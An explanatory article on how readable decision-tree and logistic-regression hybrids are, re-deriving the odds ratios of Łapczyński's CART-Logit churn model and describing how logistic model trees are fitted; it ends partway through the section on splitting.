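# Interpretability of models that combine decision trees with logistic regression

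## Decision trees, logistic regression and what it means to read a model

Decision trees and logistic regression are statistical methods for predicting an outcome with two possible values, such as whether a customer will leave a telephone company or whether a patient has heart disease. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a sequence of tests, each on one variable. A logistic regression multiplies each variable by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Both have a reputation for being readable. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists trees, rules and linear models as the small set that researchers recognise as interpretable.

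Since the 1990s, statisticians have also built models that combine decision trees with logistic regression. The hybrid CART-Logit model, which Steinberg and Cardell introduced in 1998, is a single logistic regression that takes a tree's groups as extra variables. A logistic model tree has a separate logistic regression at the end of each branch, and the best-known algorithm for building one, LMT, dates from 2003–2005. Whether a person can still read such a model depends on what it means to read a tree and a logistic regression.

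### Growing and pruning a tree

A tree-growing algorithm starts with all the training cases in one group and searches for the test on one variable that best separates the outcomes. This test is called a split. For a numerical variable, it has the form "X is at most c", and a variable with n distinct values in the data has n − 1 possible splits. A categorical variable with m values has 2^(m−1) − 1, one for each way of dividing the values into two sets. The algorithm tries every candidate, keeps the best one and repeats the search inside each of the two new groups, never revising an earlier split.

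Choosing the best cut requires a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is the Gini index, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions, so a group with only one class scores 0. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) illustrates the process with 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, which have a Gini index of 0.667. A cut at a petal length of 2.45 puts all 50 Setosa flowers on one side, with an index of 0, and the other two species on the other side, with an index of 0.5. A second cut, on petal width, divides those hundred flowers into a group of 54 with five of the wrong species and a group of 46 with one. Their average index falls from 0.5 to 0.11. The tree ends there with three leaves, which are the end points that cases reach after the tests.

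Without a limit on the tree's size, the algorithm would keep splitting until it had fitted every quirk of the training data. Early programs stopped when the next split brought too little improvement. CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, grows an overly large tree and then cuts it back. It applies a penalty for each leaf, and as the penalty rises, it first removes the branches that reduce the error least for their size. This produces a series of ever smaller trees, from which CART picks the one with the lowest error under cross-validation, which means testing on portions of the data held back from the fitting.

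Customer data make a better example for the rest of this subject. Łapczyński (2014), in *Hybrid C&RT-logit models in churn analysis*, fitted a tree and a logistic regression to records of telephone customers, some of whom had left the company ("churned"). The training sample held 1,687 customers after Łapczyński had thinned out those who stayed, which raised the share of churners to 30 percent, so the probabilities below run higher than they would among ordinary customers. Three leaves of the tree had a high risk:

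- more than 246.6 daytime minutes: probability of churn 0.718;
- at most 246.6 minutes, and four or more calls to customer service: 0.721;
- at most 246.6 minutes, at most three such calls, and an international calling plan: 0.608.

Each of these is an if-then rule because a customer reaches a leaf only by meeting every condition on the way down. The leaves do not overlap and together they cover every customer, so exactly one rule applies to each. The whole tree can also be drawn as a diagram, whereas a function of twenty variables cannot be plotted. The diagram shows only the variables that the tree splits on, one at a time, so it does not grow with the number of columns in the data set.

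It is easy to read too much into the diagram, though. When two variables carry nearly the same information, the tree may use only one of them, a problem that Loh calls masking. In the churn data, daytime charge and daytime minutes both score 61 points for variable importance, yet none of the three rules includes daytime charge. An exhaustive search also favours variables with many possible splits. A categorical variable with ten values has 511 possible splits and one with twenty has 524,287, so even if neither is related to the outcome, the second is much more likely to appear near the top of the tree.

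### Logistic regression, log-odds and odds ratios

Logistic regression works with odds. If the probability of an event is p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The model sets the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equal to a weighted sum:

log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ

Each product of a coefficient β and a variable X is a linear term. The formula p = 1/(1+e^(−s)) converts the sum, s, back to a probability. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. No formula gives these coefficients directly, so software starts with a guess and improves it step by step.

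Raising X₁ by one unit, with the other variables fixed, adds β₁ to the log-odds and therefore multiplies the odds by e^β₁. This factor is the odds ratio. Łapczyński's regression has 13 variables, among them the international plan (coefficient 2.466), calls to customer service (0.511 per call) and daytime minutes (0.014 per minute). Take a customer with an account length of 100, 200 daytime minutes, 200 evening minutes, four international calls, one call to customer service, no calling plans, and a home in a state without a coefficient of its own. The sum is

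−5.594 + 0.300 + 2.800 + 1.000 − 0.308 + 0.511 = −1.291,

which gives odds of 0.275 and a probability of 0.216. An international plan adds 2.466 to the sum. The odds go up to 3.24 and the probability to 0.764. For the same customer with the plan, the tree's figure is 0.608.

The odds ratio for the plan is 11.78, but the customer's probability of churning has risen by a factor of only 3.5. Łapczyński describes the *probability* of churning as almost 12 times higher with the plan. That cannot be true in general, because multiplying a probability above one twelfth by 12 gives a result above 1. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two invented people, Alice and Bob, whose risks are 0.10 and 0.25. An odds ratio of 5 raises Alice's risk to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, so the same coefficient moves Bob over a threshold of 0.5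 but not Alice.

The size of an odds ratio also depends on the variable's unit. The odds ratio for daytime minutes is 1.01, so Łapczyński calls the relationship "almost unobservable", but that is the factor for a single minute. Over 100 minutes the odds roughly quadruple, since e^1.4 is about 4.1. Comparing odds ratios between models is riskier still. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, repeats a warning that odds ratios also reflect whatever the model leaves out, which changes with the choice of variables. This problem also applies when comparing a combined model's coefficients with those of a plain regression.

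### Why people combine them

Researchers usually combine decision trees with logistic regression because each method is strong where the other is weak. According to *A new hybrid classification algorithm for customer churn prediction*, trees handle linear relations poorly, and logistic regression handles interactions poorly, where the effect of one variable depends on another.

A tree's prediction is constant within each leaf, so it can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main limitation of ordinary trees for continuous outcomes. To stay within 0.05 of a straight line rising from 0 to 1, a tree needs ten leaves. If a second variable has its own slope, the tree must repeat those ten steps inside each of the first ten, which makes a hundred leaves. A linear model needs only one coefficient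 per variable and an intercept. Everyone in a leaf also gets the same probability, so a tree can produce no more distinct probabilities than it has leaves. In the churn tree, a customer with 247 daytime minutes and one with 350 both get 0.718.

The tree handles interactions well, and an analyst doesn't have to specify them. In the churn tree, the international plan matters only for customers with few minutes and few service calls. Once a customer with few minutes has called customer service four times, the probability of churn is 0.721 with or without the plan. In the regression, the plan multiplies the odds of churn by 11.78 for every customer, because the formula has no interaction term unless an analyst adds one.

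A plain logistic regression can include interactions, but adding them by hand is laborious and makes its coefficients harder to read. Zhang and Loh (2014), in *PLUTO*, tried it with data on 270 patients tested for heart disease. They selected variables, merged categories, checked for curved effects and then searched all pairs of the remaining variables. They found one interaction, between cholesterol and "oldpeak", a measurement from an exercise electrocardiogram. Its p-value was 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard. Adding it changed the coefficient of oldpeak from 0.624 to 2.289 and introduced a further term of −0.006 times cholesterol times oldpeak. The 2.289 is the effect of oldpeak only when cholesterol is zero. The effective coefficient is about 1.09 at a cholesterol level of 200 and about 0.49 at 300. Zhang and Loh call the final equation hard to interpret and the procedure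 subjective.

### Simulatability and decomposability

The word "interpretable" covers several properties, and much of the disagreement about combined models comes from confusing them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes these properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take a case's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also discusses the transparency of the training algorithm, which matters less here. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) adds that a reader can interpret a model's parts without understanding the whole.

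Lipton also notes that a tree's total size and the work needed for one prediction can grow at very different rates. A diagram of a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves would fill a wall, but any single case passes through only ten tests. In logistic regression, every variable enters every prediction. The churn regression takes up to 13 multiplications, a sum and an exponential, so most readers would need a calculator. To find out only whether the probability exceeds one half, they can skip the exponential and look at the sign of the sum.

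The literature has no agreed limit on how large a tree or linear model can get before a person can no longer follow it. Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, count a tree-based model as interpretable if it divides the data into fewer than about ten regions. A benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), keeps its trees simulatable by capping their depth; a cap of three tests would allow at most eight leaves. Molnar and colleagues consider linear models hard to interpret when they have hundreds of features with complex interactions, which is well beyond what most people would care to compute by hand. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, sets no threshold and treats interpretability as a matter of degree that declines as the tree grows or the number of inputs increases. That seems sensible, given how arbitrary the thresholds are.

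Both models stay decomposable for longer as they grow. A split such as "more than three calls to customer service" means the same in a tree of any size, although deep in a large tree it applies only to cases that have met a long list of earlier conditions. A coefficient can be read on the log-odds scale however many others the model has, provided that the variables make sense and do not interact, but its meaning always depends on which other variables are included. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

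Räz argues that linear models and trees are readable in different ways. If a reader knows how a linear model's output responds to a small change at one point, they know how it responds everywhere. For logistic regression, this is true only of the log-odds, as Alice and Bob found. A tree's behaviour in one region doesn't show how it behaves in the next, so the reader has to begin with the whole partition and work down. Räz also examines MARS, a regression method that combines features of linear models and trees, and finds that its measure of simplicity adds a quantity for variables to one for splits, with no theoretical reason for any particular weighting. A tree combined with logistic regressions raises the same difficulty, because both the tree and the regressions have to be kept small.

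### What researchers have said about the combination

Researchers disagree about whether the combination stays readable. Hara and Hayashi write that slanted splits and linear models in the leaves "tend to degrade the interpretability of the models owing to their complex structure". Raymaekers and colleagues write that putting linear models in the leaves "preserves the intuitive interpretation of decision trees". Łapczyński, writing about the hybrid CART-Logit model, says that combining a tree with logistic regression "enriches the model interpretation", because the analyst gets odds ratios that a tree alone does not provide.

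Zhang and Loh distinguish more sharply between these models. They call the fitted hybrid CART-Logit model "hard to interpret", but say that a tree with logistic regressions in its leaves "inherits the interpretability of tree-based models" and that its structure serves as a graphical description of the data. Their only complaint about LMT is that it is slow to compute. They were proposing their own logistic regression tree, PLUTO, so they had an interest in this verdict, as Raymaekers and colleagues had in theirs. All of these are passing remarks, and none is based on a test with readers.

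Some of the conflict arises because the researchers have different models in mind. The trees of Raymaekers and colleagues predict a continuous quantity, so they don't involve log-odds, and they use only one predictor at each node. They concede that using several predictors per node makes it harder to work out how much each one matters. Hara and Hayashi's measure counts regions but not what is inside them. Suppose a tree with eight leaves had a regression like the churn model, with 13 coefficients and an intercept, in every leaf. It would pass their test with eight regions, and a reader could follow any one customer through three splits and a single equation, but checking the entire model would mean checking 112 fitted numbers.

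## The hybrid CART-Logit model and what its coefficients mean

The hybrid CART-Logit model fits one regression to all the customers, so it needs only 21 numbers instead of 112. With eight leaves and 13 variables, it has an intercept, 13 coefficients for the variables and seven for the leaves. But the tree and the regression are no longer separate. A customer's leaf and daytime minutes both enter the same sum, even though the leaf depends on the minutes, and this changes what the coefficients mean.

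### Building the model

Steinberg and Cardell described the procedure in *The hybrid CART-logit model in classification and data mining* (1998). The analyst grows a CART tree and notes which leaf each case reaches. Each leaf then becomes a leaf indicator, a variable equal to 1 for the cases in that leaf and 0 for all others. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the whole data set with these indicators as inputs, and then adds ordinary linear terms for the variables that the tree had to choose from. For a tree with m leaves, the result is

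log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + γ₂U₂ + … + γₘUₘ

where the Us are the leaf indicators. Zhang and Loh write the sum with an indicator for every leaf, but in practice the analyst has to leave one out. Each case is in exactly one leaf, so the indicators always add up to 1 and the last one contains nothing that the others lack. The leaf without an indicator becomes the reference, and each γ compares another leaf with it.

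A more obvious way to combine the two methods is to fit a separate regression inside each leaf, as Lindahl and Winship did in 1994 with a different kind of tree. Steinberg and Cardell tried this with CART and found it unsuccessful. Zhang and Loh quote their explanation that once CART has stopped splitting, "the information remaining in the nodes is insufficient to support further statistical analysis". Łapczyński lists their more specific reasons. Each regression has only a fraction of the cases, and both the outcome and the predictors vary less inside a leaf than in the full data. The regressions may also include different variables, and any pattern found in a leaf applies only there.

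Splitting the churn data quickly reduces the number of cases available for each regression. Łapczyński allowed leaves as small as 85 customers. If 72 percent of them had churned, only about 24 stayers would remain, which is very few for estimating a dozen coefficients. Łapczyński (2009), in *Projektowanie, ocena i wykorzystanie danych rynkowych*, had earlier tried both designs on 460 Polish car buyers who had said whether they would prefer a new or a used car. A tree with a single split on sex led to two regressions with no variable in common: safety and functionality for women, and two stages of family life for men. Together they classified 67 percent of the respondents correctly, compared with 69 percent for a single regression with the indicators of a four-leaf tree. The difference of 11 people is weak support for Steinberg and Cardell's view.

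The analyst must also decide how to handle missing values. CART can place a customer whose daytime minutes are unknown by using a surrogate, a backup test on another variable that sorts customers in nearly the same way. Logistic regression drops the customer. Steinberg and Cardell suggested remedies including filling in the missing value, adding an indicator for missingness, and using the tree's probability for incomplete cases and the hybrid's for everyone else. Under the last remedy, the hybrid's odds ratios don't apply to the incomplete cases.

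### From the tree to the hybrid

Before the linear terms go in, the regression is just the tree in another notation. Take a leaf with n customers, of whom c churned. They all have the same indicators, so the regression must give them all the same probability p. Their contribution to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fitting maximises, is

c·log(p) + (n − c)·log(1 − p)

which is largest at p = c/n. That is the share of churners in the leaf, and it is also the tree's prediction. Since every leaf has a coefficient of its own (or, for the reference leaf, the intercept), the fit can reach the maximum in all of them at once.

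At this stage the coefficients are easy to read. In the churn tree, leaf 3 (more than 246.6 daytime minutes) and leaf 5 (fewer minutes but at least four service calls) have churn probabilities of 0.718 and 0.721. With leaf 3 as the reference, the coefficient of leaf 5 would be log(0.721/0.279) − log(0.718/0.282), or about 0.015, which gives an odds ratio of 1.015. The two leaves therefore have practically the same risk, as in the diagram.

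Adding even one linear term, such as evening minutes, gives two customers in the same leaf different probabilities unless their values for that term are equal. The average prediction for the training customers in each leaf still matches the tree's figure. Maximum likelihood imposes one equation for each coefficient, and the equation for a leaf indicator requires the predicted probabilities in that leaf to add up to the number of churners. In leaf 5, the average is therefore still 0.721. This match is no longer guaranteed if an analyst drops some of the indicators as insignificant.

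The leaf coefficients lose their old meaning, however. Each now brings its leaf's average to the right level after all the linear terms are included. Anyone can still draw a tree with four leaves and find a customer's place in it, so Zhang and Loh are a little harsh in calling such a hybrid hard to interpret. But the leaf no longer gives the customer's probability, and its coefficient no longer gives its risk relative to other leaves.

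The hybrid can fit the cases in one leaf worse than the plain tree does, even on the training data, where the hybrid's total log-likelihood cannot be lower than the tree's. All the leaves share one set of linear coefficients, so a slope that suits most of them can be wrong for one. If evening minutes raised the risk in most leaves but lowered it in one, the shared slope would probably worsen the fit there.

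An analyst could compare the log-likelihoods of the tree and the hybrid in each leaf, and keep the tree's probability wherever the hybrid does worse. This would make the model harder to describe, because none of the coefficients would apply to the cases in those leaves.

### Łapczyński's churn model

Łapczyński's study makes it possible to follow all of this in a published model. The data describe 5,000 telephone customers. Before building the hybrid, Łapczyński cut the tree back to four leaves and made leaf 3 the reference:

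| Leaf | Customers | Churn in the tree | Leaf coefficient | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 246.6 daytime minutes | 0.718 | reference | – |
| 5 | at most 246.6 minutes, four or more service calls | 0.721 | 0.939 | 2.56 |
| 6 | at most 246.6 minutes, at most three service calls, international plan | 0.608 | −0.893 | 0.41 |
| 7 | at most 246.6 minutes, at most three service calls, no international plan | below 0.30 | −2.664 | 0.07 |

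The figure for leaf 7 follows from the others because 30 percent of the training sample churned and the other leaves are all far above that. The regression also has linear terms for 15 variables, including the international plan (1.205) and daytime minutes (0.005 per minute). The number of service calls has no linear term because it was no longer significant once the leaf indicators were in the model.

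The tree and the coefficient table differ most obviously on leaf 5. In the tree, customers in leaf 5 churn at about the same rate as those in leaf 3, but their odds ratio in the table is 2.56. Łapczyński again interprets an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Interpreting it correctly doesn't resolve the conflict, because the odds in the two leaves are 2.58 and 2.55, a ratio of about 1.

The figure of 2.56 compares a customer in leaf 5 with a customer in leaf 3 who has the same values of all the other variables, including daytime minutes. No such pair exists, because everyone in leaf 3 has more than 246.6 minutes and everyone in leaf 5 has at most that many. The linear term for minutes contributes more for customers in leaf 3, and the coefficient of leaf 5 compensates for this. At 0.005 per minute, the coefficient of 0.939 equals the contribution of about 188 minutes. A customer in leaf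 5 with 100 minutes therefore has the same odds as an otherwise identical customer in leaf 3 with 288.

The international plan has a published odds ratio of 3.34. This is correct for customers in leaves 3 and 5, because they stay in the same leaf whether or not they have the plan. For a customer with at most 246.6 minutes and at most three service calls, taking the plan also means moving from leaf 7 to leaf 6. The log-odds change by

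1.205 − 0.893 + 2.664 = 2.976

and e^2.976 is about 19.6. The published figure is too low by a factor of almost six.

Leaves 3, 5 and 6 have at most 0.645 stayers for each churner, and the training sample has 506 churners, so these leaves can hold at most 326 of the 1,181 stayers. At least 855 stayers must therefore be in leaf 7, which is more than half of the 1,687 customers. Łapczyński notes that the plan's odds ratio fell from 11.78 in the plain regression to 3.34 in the hybrid, but it rose for most customers.

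Service calls have no coefficient, but a customer's fourth call can have the largest effect of any single step in the model. It moves a customer in leaf 7 to leaf 5, which adds 0.939 + 2.664 = 3.603 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by 36.7. It moves a customer with the international plan from leaf 6 to leaf 5, which multiplies the odds by 6.2. The second, third, fifth and sixth calls have no effect. In the plain regression, every call multiplied the odds by 1.67.

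Daytime minutes have both a slope and a jump. Within a leaf, 100 more minutes multiply the odds of leaving by about 1.65. Crossing 246.6 minutes multiplies them by about 14 for a customer who starts in leaf 7, and by about 0.39 for one who starts in leaf 5. The model therefore predicts that a customer who calls service often is less likely to leave after crossing that threshold. This may be a real pattern, but the coefficients can't show whether it is. The tree tests minutes first and never splits the heavy users by service calls, so leaf 3 mixes those who call service often with those who never do, and the hybrid treats them alike.

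### Why "held fixed" fails

All these errors come from the standard reading of an odds ratio, in which one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Leaf indicators are functions of the same variables that have linear terms, so it is often impossible to change a variable that the tree uses while holding everything else in the model fixed.

Statisticians know the problem from simpler models. Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, uses the example of a regression that contains both x and x². Nobody can change x and hold x² constant, except by going from x to −x. Hoaglin rejects the phrase "held constant" for all regressions, because most data come from processes that held nothing constant. Hardin (2016), in a comment on that paper, defends the phrase as slightly vague but harmless. But they agree about variables that enter a model more than once, and Hardin found no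 textbook on his own shelf that recommends the phrase in such cases.

Hardin also argues that researchers may calculate whatever they like from a fitted model, even for combinations of values that don't appear in the sample. This is reasonable for an unusual mixture of evening and night minutes, because a future customer could have it. But it doesn't justify the odds ratio of 2.56, because a customer with 200 daytime minutes cannot be in leaf 3.

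For models with squares and products, Hoaglin calculates the whole effect of a variable by taking its own coefficient and adding, for each dependent term, that term's coefficient multiplied by the rate at which the term changes. This rule doesn't carry over directly to the hybrid, because a leaf indicator has a rate of change of zero everywhere except at the cut, where it jumps. Applied to daytime minutes, the rule would give 0.005 per minute and miss the factor of 14. The analyst has to compare two complete predictions instead.

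Another of Hoaglin's examples shows how arbitrary the published figure of 3.34 is. If 2x + 5t fits some data, then −3x + 5(t + x) gives the same predictions, so the coefficient of x depends on how the analyst has written the other term. In the churn model, an analyst could likewise replace the indicators of leaves 6 and 7 with one indicator for both leaves together and another for customers in leaves 3 and 5 who have the international plan. Every prediction would stay the same, but the coefficient of the plan would become 2.976 and its odds ratio 19.6.

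The choice of reference leaf matters in a similar way. In Łapczyński's table, leaf 6 is compared with leaf 3 at equal minutes, which is impossible. Its p-value of 0.060 therefore doesn't show that it is the least important leaf, even though it looks that way. If leaf 7 were the reference, leaf 6's coefficient would be 1.771 instead of −0.893.

Sagan and Łapczyński (2014), in *Badania marketingowe*, also built a hybrid model, using a survey of 1,100 people to predict who decides on purchases of durable goods in Polish households. The tree separates respondents by whether they decide on savings and on everyday shopping. Of those who decide on both, 60 percent also decide on durable goods. The share is 35 percent for those who decide only on savings, 34 percent for those who decide on neither, and 16 percent for those who decide only on everyday shopping.

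The regression kept one leaf indicator, for people who decide on both everyday shopping and savings, with a coefficient of 2.11 and an odds ratio of 8.27. Sagan and Łapczyński interpret this as a probability more than eight times higher than among other respondents, ceteris paribus. But everyone in that leaf also gets the model's coefficient of −0.92 for deciding on everyday shopping. When someone who already decides on savings takes over the everyday shopping, both coefficients apply, and the odds are multiplied by only about 3.3 (e^(2.11 − 0.92)). The factor of eight is correct only in comparison with people who decide on everyday shopping but not savings. The tree alone gives nearly the same odds ratios, 2.8 for the first comparison and 7.9 for the second.

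In the study of car buyers, the fourth stage of family life has an odds ratio of 2.22. But a woman who goes from the first stage to the fourth also moves from a leaf with an odds ratio of 1.19 to one with an odds ratio of 5.75, so her odds are multiplied by 2.22 × 5.75/1.19, or 10.7. All three of these hybrids therefore have at least one published odds ratio that is wrong by a factor of more than two for some group of people.

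Loh's *Logistic Regression Tree Analysis* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar problem. It models whether each of 3,666 trees in a Minnesota forest blew down in a 1999 thunderstorm. The coefficient for local storm intensity is 4.42 in a model that also includes the logarithm of trunk diameter, −1.48 when an interaction between the two is added, and 4.63 in another model with tree species but no interaction. Loh calls interpreting such coefficients "futile". This is true of a single coefficient read alone, but the model can still be interpreted. In the model with the interaction, the effect of intensity is −1.482 plus 2.235 times the logarithm of the diameter in centimetres. The negative coefficient is therefore the effect for a trunk one centimetre thick, where the logarithm is zero. For a trunk 20 centimetres thick, the effect is 5.2, so a stronger storm makes the tree more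 likely to blow down, as expected.

### Recovering the effects leaf by leaf

The hybrid allows the same kind of repair. To find the effect of changing a variable from a to b, the reader runs the customer through the tree twice, once with each value, and computes

change in log-odds = β(b − a) + γ(leaf at b) − γ(leaf at a)

where γ is zero for the reference leaf and β is zero if the variable has no linear term. Raising e to this power gives the odds ratio. If the customer stays in the same leaf, the two γs cancel and the ordinary reading is correct. For the churn model, the results fit into a small table:

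| Change | Published odds ratio | Starting in leaf 7 | Starting in leaf 6 | Starting in leaf 5 | Starting in leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the international plan | 3.34 | 19.6 | has it already | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| Going from three service calls to four | none | 36.7 | 6.2 | has four already | 1 |
| Going from 246 to 247 daytime minutes | 1.01 | 14.4 | 2.5 | 0.39 | above the cut already |

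The difference is large enough to change a decision. The earlier customer had 200 daytime minutes, 200 evening minutes, four international calls, one service call and no plans. If that customer also has 200 night minutes and an international charge of 3, the hybrid's sum is −1.891 and the probability of churn is 0.131. Applying the published odds ratio for the international plan would raise the probability to 0.335, but the model predicts 0.747 for the same customer with the plan.

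Łapczyński's claim that the hybrid enriches the interpretation is partly right, because the hybrid contains information that neither the regression nor the tree has alone. A plain regression gives the international plan one odds ratio for all customers, and the tree shows no effect of the plan outside leaves 6 and 7. The hybrid shows a strong effect in one group and a moderate one in the others. It also gives customers individual probabilities, whereas the tree gives only four different ones. But the enrichment appears in the second table, which Łapczyński did not compute, and can't be seen in the odds ratios he published.

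Most of the coefficients can be interpreted as in any logistic regression. Of the 15 variables with linear terms, 13 do not appear in the tree, so changing them never moves a customer to another leaf. Several of their odds ratios are almost the same as in the plain regression. The odds ratio for the voice mail plan is 0.33 in both models, and the odds ratio for living in Montana is 3.65 in the plain regression and 3.64 in the hybrid. But CART selects the variables that best separate churners from stayers, so the variables whose coefficients are hard to interpret tend to be the important ones.

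Even the right effect needs a confidence interval to show how certain it is. Zhang and Loh warn of complex collinearity between the leaf indicators and the predictors, meaning that they partly duplicate each other. The international plan is a clear example, because everyone in leaf 6 has it and nobody in leaf 7 does. Once the model includes the leaf indicators, it can estimate the plan's linear coefficient only from customers in leaves 3 and 5, who make up less than half of the sample. The standard error is 0.418, compared with 0.192 in the plain regression, so the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of 3.34 runs from about 1.5 to 7.6. An interval for the figure of 19.6 would require the covariances between three coefficients, which statistical software can produce but tables like Łapczyński's leave out.

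The p-values of the leaf indicators are also smaller than they should be. The tree found its leaves by searching the same customers for the cuts that best separate churners from stayers, but the regression tests the leaves as if they had been chosen in advance. Zhang and Loh add that the hybrid inherits CART's bias towards variables with many possible splits. A leaf produced by this bias would still get an indicator, a coefficient and possibly a small p-value. Growing the tree on one part of the data and fitting the regression on another would solve the first problem, but each would have a smaller sample.

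Larger trees take more work to interpret. Four leaves make six pairs, and the table above covers every move between them that a change in one variable can cause. CART's first tree for the car buyers had 17 leaves, or 136 pairs. A change in a single variable can connect only some of these, but working through them by hand would still be tedious. Łapczyński pruned the churn tree before fitting the hybrid, and anyone who wants to interpret the result has good reason to do the same.

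### Accuracy in the churn study

Łapczyński tested the three models on 1,506 customers he had not used to fit them, 201 of whom had churned. Accuracy is the share of all customers that a model classifies correctly. Recall is the share of churners that it identifies, and precision is the share of its churn predictions that are correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Customers flagged as churners |
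|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.439 | 369 |
| Hybrid | 0.689 | 0.866 | 0.282 | 616 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.523 | 0.915 | 0.208 | 886 |

The tree is the most accurate and the hybrid comes second. Łapczyński presents the choice as one between better prediction and richer interpretation. None of the models is more accurate than simply predicting that nobody churns, which would be right for 1,305 of the 1,506 customers (an accuracy of 0.867). That prediction would be useless to a company that wants to keep its customers, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

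The figures also depend heavily on the cut-off, the probability above which a customer counts as a churner, which Łapczyński does not state. The plain regression flags 59 percent of the test customers, although only 13 percent churned. Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, so the hybrid's higher recall than the tree's is no evidence that it recognises churners better.

Łapczyński's lift figures avoid this problem because they are based on ranking customers by predicted risk, which needs no cut-off. Among the 30 percent of customers that the tree ranks as riskiest, churners are 2.95 times as common as in the whole group. For the hybrid, the figure is 2.80. Contacting those customers would reach about 88 percent of all churners with the tree and 84 percent with the hybrid. Contacting the riskiest 50 percent would reach about 93 and 90 percent. The tree still does better, but by much less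 than the gap between 0.837 and 0.689 suggests.

Under-sampling affects the probabilities more than the odds ratios. Łapczyński removed about 60 percent of the stayers from the training data, from 2,988 down to 1,181, which multiplies every customer's predicted odds of churning by about 2.5. In a logistic regression, this changes the intercept and should leave the other coefficients roughly where they were. The factor of 19.6 therefore still applies, but the probabilities need correcting before anyone applies them to ordinary customers. For the customer in the example, the probability falls from 0.131 to 0.056 without the international plan, and from 0.747 to 0.54 with it. The probability for leaf 3 falls from 0.718 to about 0.50.

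The models rank similarly in the two other studies. Among the car buyers, the tree classified 70.4 percent correctly, the hybrid 69.4 percent and the plain regression 66.7 percent. In the household survey, the tree classified 66 percent correctly and the hybrid 65 percent, but the hybrid identified 66 percent of the people who decide on durable goods, compared with 59 percent for the tree. Sagan and Łapczyński consider this an improvement in prediction. They set the hybrid's cut-off at 0.3135, the share of such people in the data, so here too the cut-off may explain the gain. Łapczyński mentions other data sets on which the hybrid did better than a single tree.

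The churn results come from one data set, and its customers may not be real. The tidymodels data set *mlc churn* has the same number of customers and the same kinds of variables, and its documentation repeats a note from one of the source files that the data are "artificial based on claims similar to real world". If Łapczyński used the same data, the arithmetic of the coefficients still holds, but the cut at 246.6 minutes and the jump at the fourth service call may reflect how somebody generated the records, and a telephone company should not rely on them.

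## Logistic model trees and how their leaves are read

In the hybrid CART-Logit model, 100 more evening minutes change the log-odds by the same amount for every customer. A logistic model tree (LMT) removes this restriction by giving each leaf its own logistic regression. Steinberg and Cardell tried separate regressions in the leaves of a CART tree and found that too little information remained there. LMT eases this problem by starting each leaf's regression from one already fitted to a larger group of cases, so a leaf's coefficients also reflect cases outside that leaf.

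### From M5 to LMT

The idea of putting regressions in the leaves comes from M5, an algorithm that Quinlan published in 1992 for predicting numerical outcomes. Its trees, called model trees, have an ordinary linear regression in each leaf. A later version, M5′, first grows a tree and then fits a regression at every node, using only the variables that appear in the splits below that node. It drops terms that add little, and it replaces a whole branch with one regression where it expects that to lower the error. Finally, it averages the prediction in each leaf with the predictions of the regressions at the nodes above it. An average of linear formulas is also linear, so each leaf still needs only one formula.

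M5′ predicts numbers, so it can't directly predict a class, such as whether a customer churns. In 1998, Frank and colleagues grew one tree per class and chose the class whose tree gave the highest value, but this leaves the reader with several trees to interpret. Landwehr, Hall and Frank (2005), in *Logistic Model Trees*, replaced the linear regressions with logistic ones, so a single tree gives a probability for every class.

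### Fitting a regression in rounds

At the root of the tree, LMT fits a logistic regression to all the training cases. It uses LogitBoost, a method by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani that starts with log-odds of zero for every case and improves them in rounds. With two classes, a round has four steps:

1. Compute each case's current probability p of belonging to class one. In the first round, p is 0.5 for all of them.
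2. Give each case a target, which is 1/p if it belongs to class one and −1/(1−p) if it does not, and a weight of p(1−p).
3. For each variable, find the straight line that best predicts the targets, multiplying each squared error by the case's weight.
4. Add the best of these lines to the log-odds.

A case with a probability of 0.9 for class one has a target of 1.11 if it belongs to that class and −10 if it doesn't. The cases that the current formula gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on the next line.

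Each line contains only one variable, so a round changes one slope and the intercept. With enough rounds, the result would match an ordinary logistic regression on all the variables. LMT stops earlier and uses cross-validation to choose the number of rounds. It holds back a fifth of the cases, runs up to 200 rounds on the rest and counts the errors on the held-back cases after each round. It repeats this for each of the other four fifths, picks the number of rounds with the fewest total errors, and runs that many on all the cases. The formula contains only the variables picked in this final run.

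Shorter formulas are easier to read, and Landwehr and colleagues also argue that irrelevant variables give a distorted picture of a model's subject. But stopping early makes the coefficients harder to interpret, because they haven't reached their maximum-likelihood values and are usually closer to zero. The standard errors in Łapczyński's tables rest on maximum likelihood, so the formulas for those errors don't apply to an LMT leaf, and a reader can't tell from the coefficients alone which of them are uncertain.

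### Splitting, refitting and pruning

After fitting a regression at the root, LMT splits the cases without using that regression. It uses the splitting criterion of C4.5, another tree-growing program by Quinlan. Like CART, C4.5 chooses the test that best separates the classes, but it gives a categorical variable one branch for each value.

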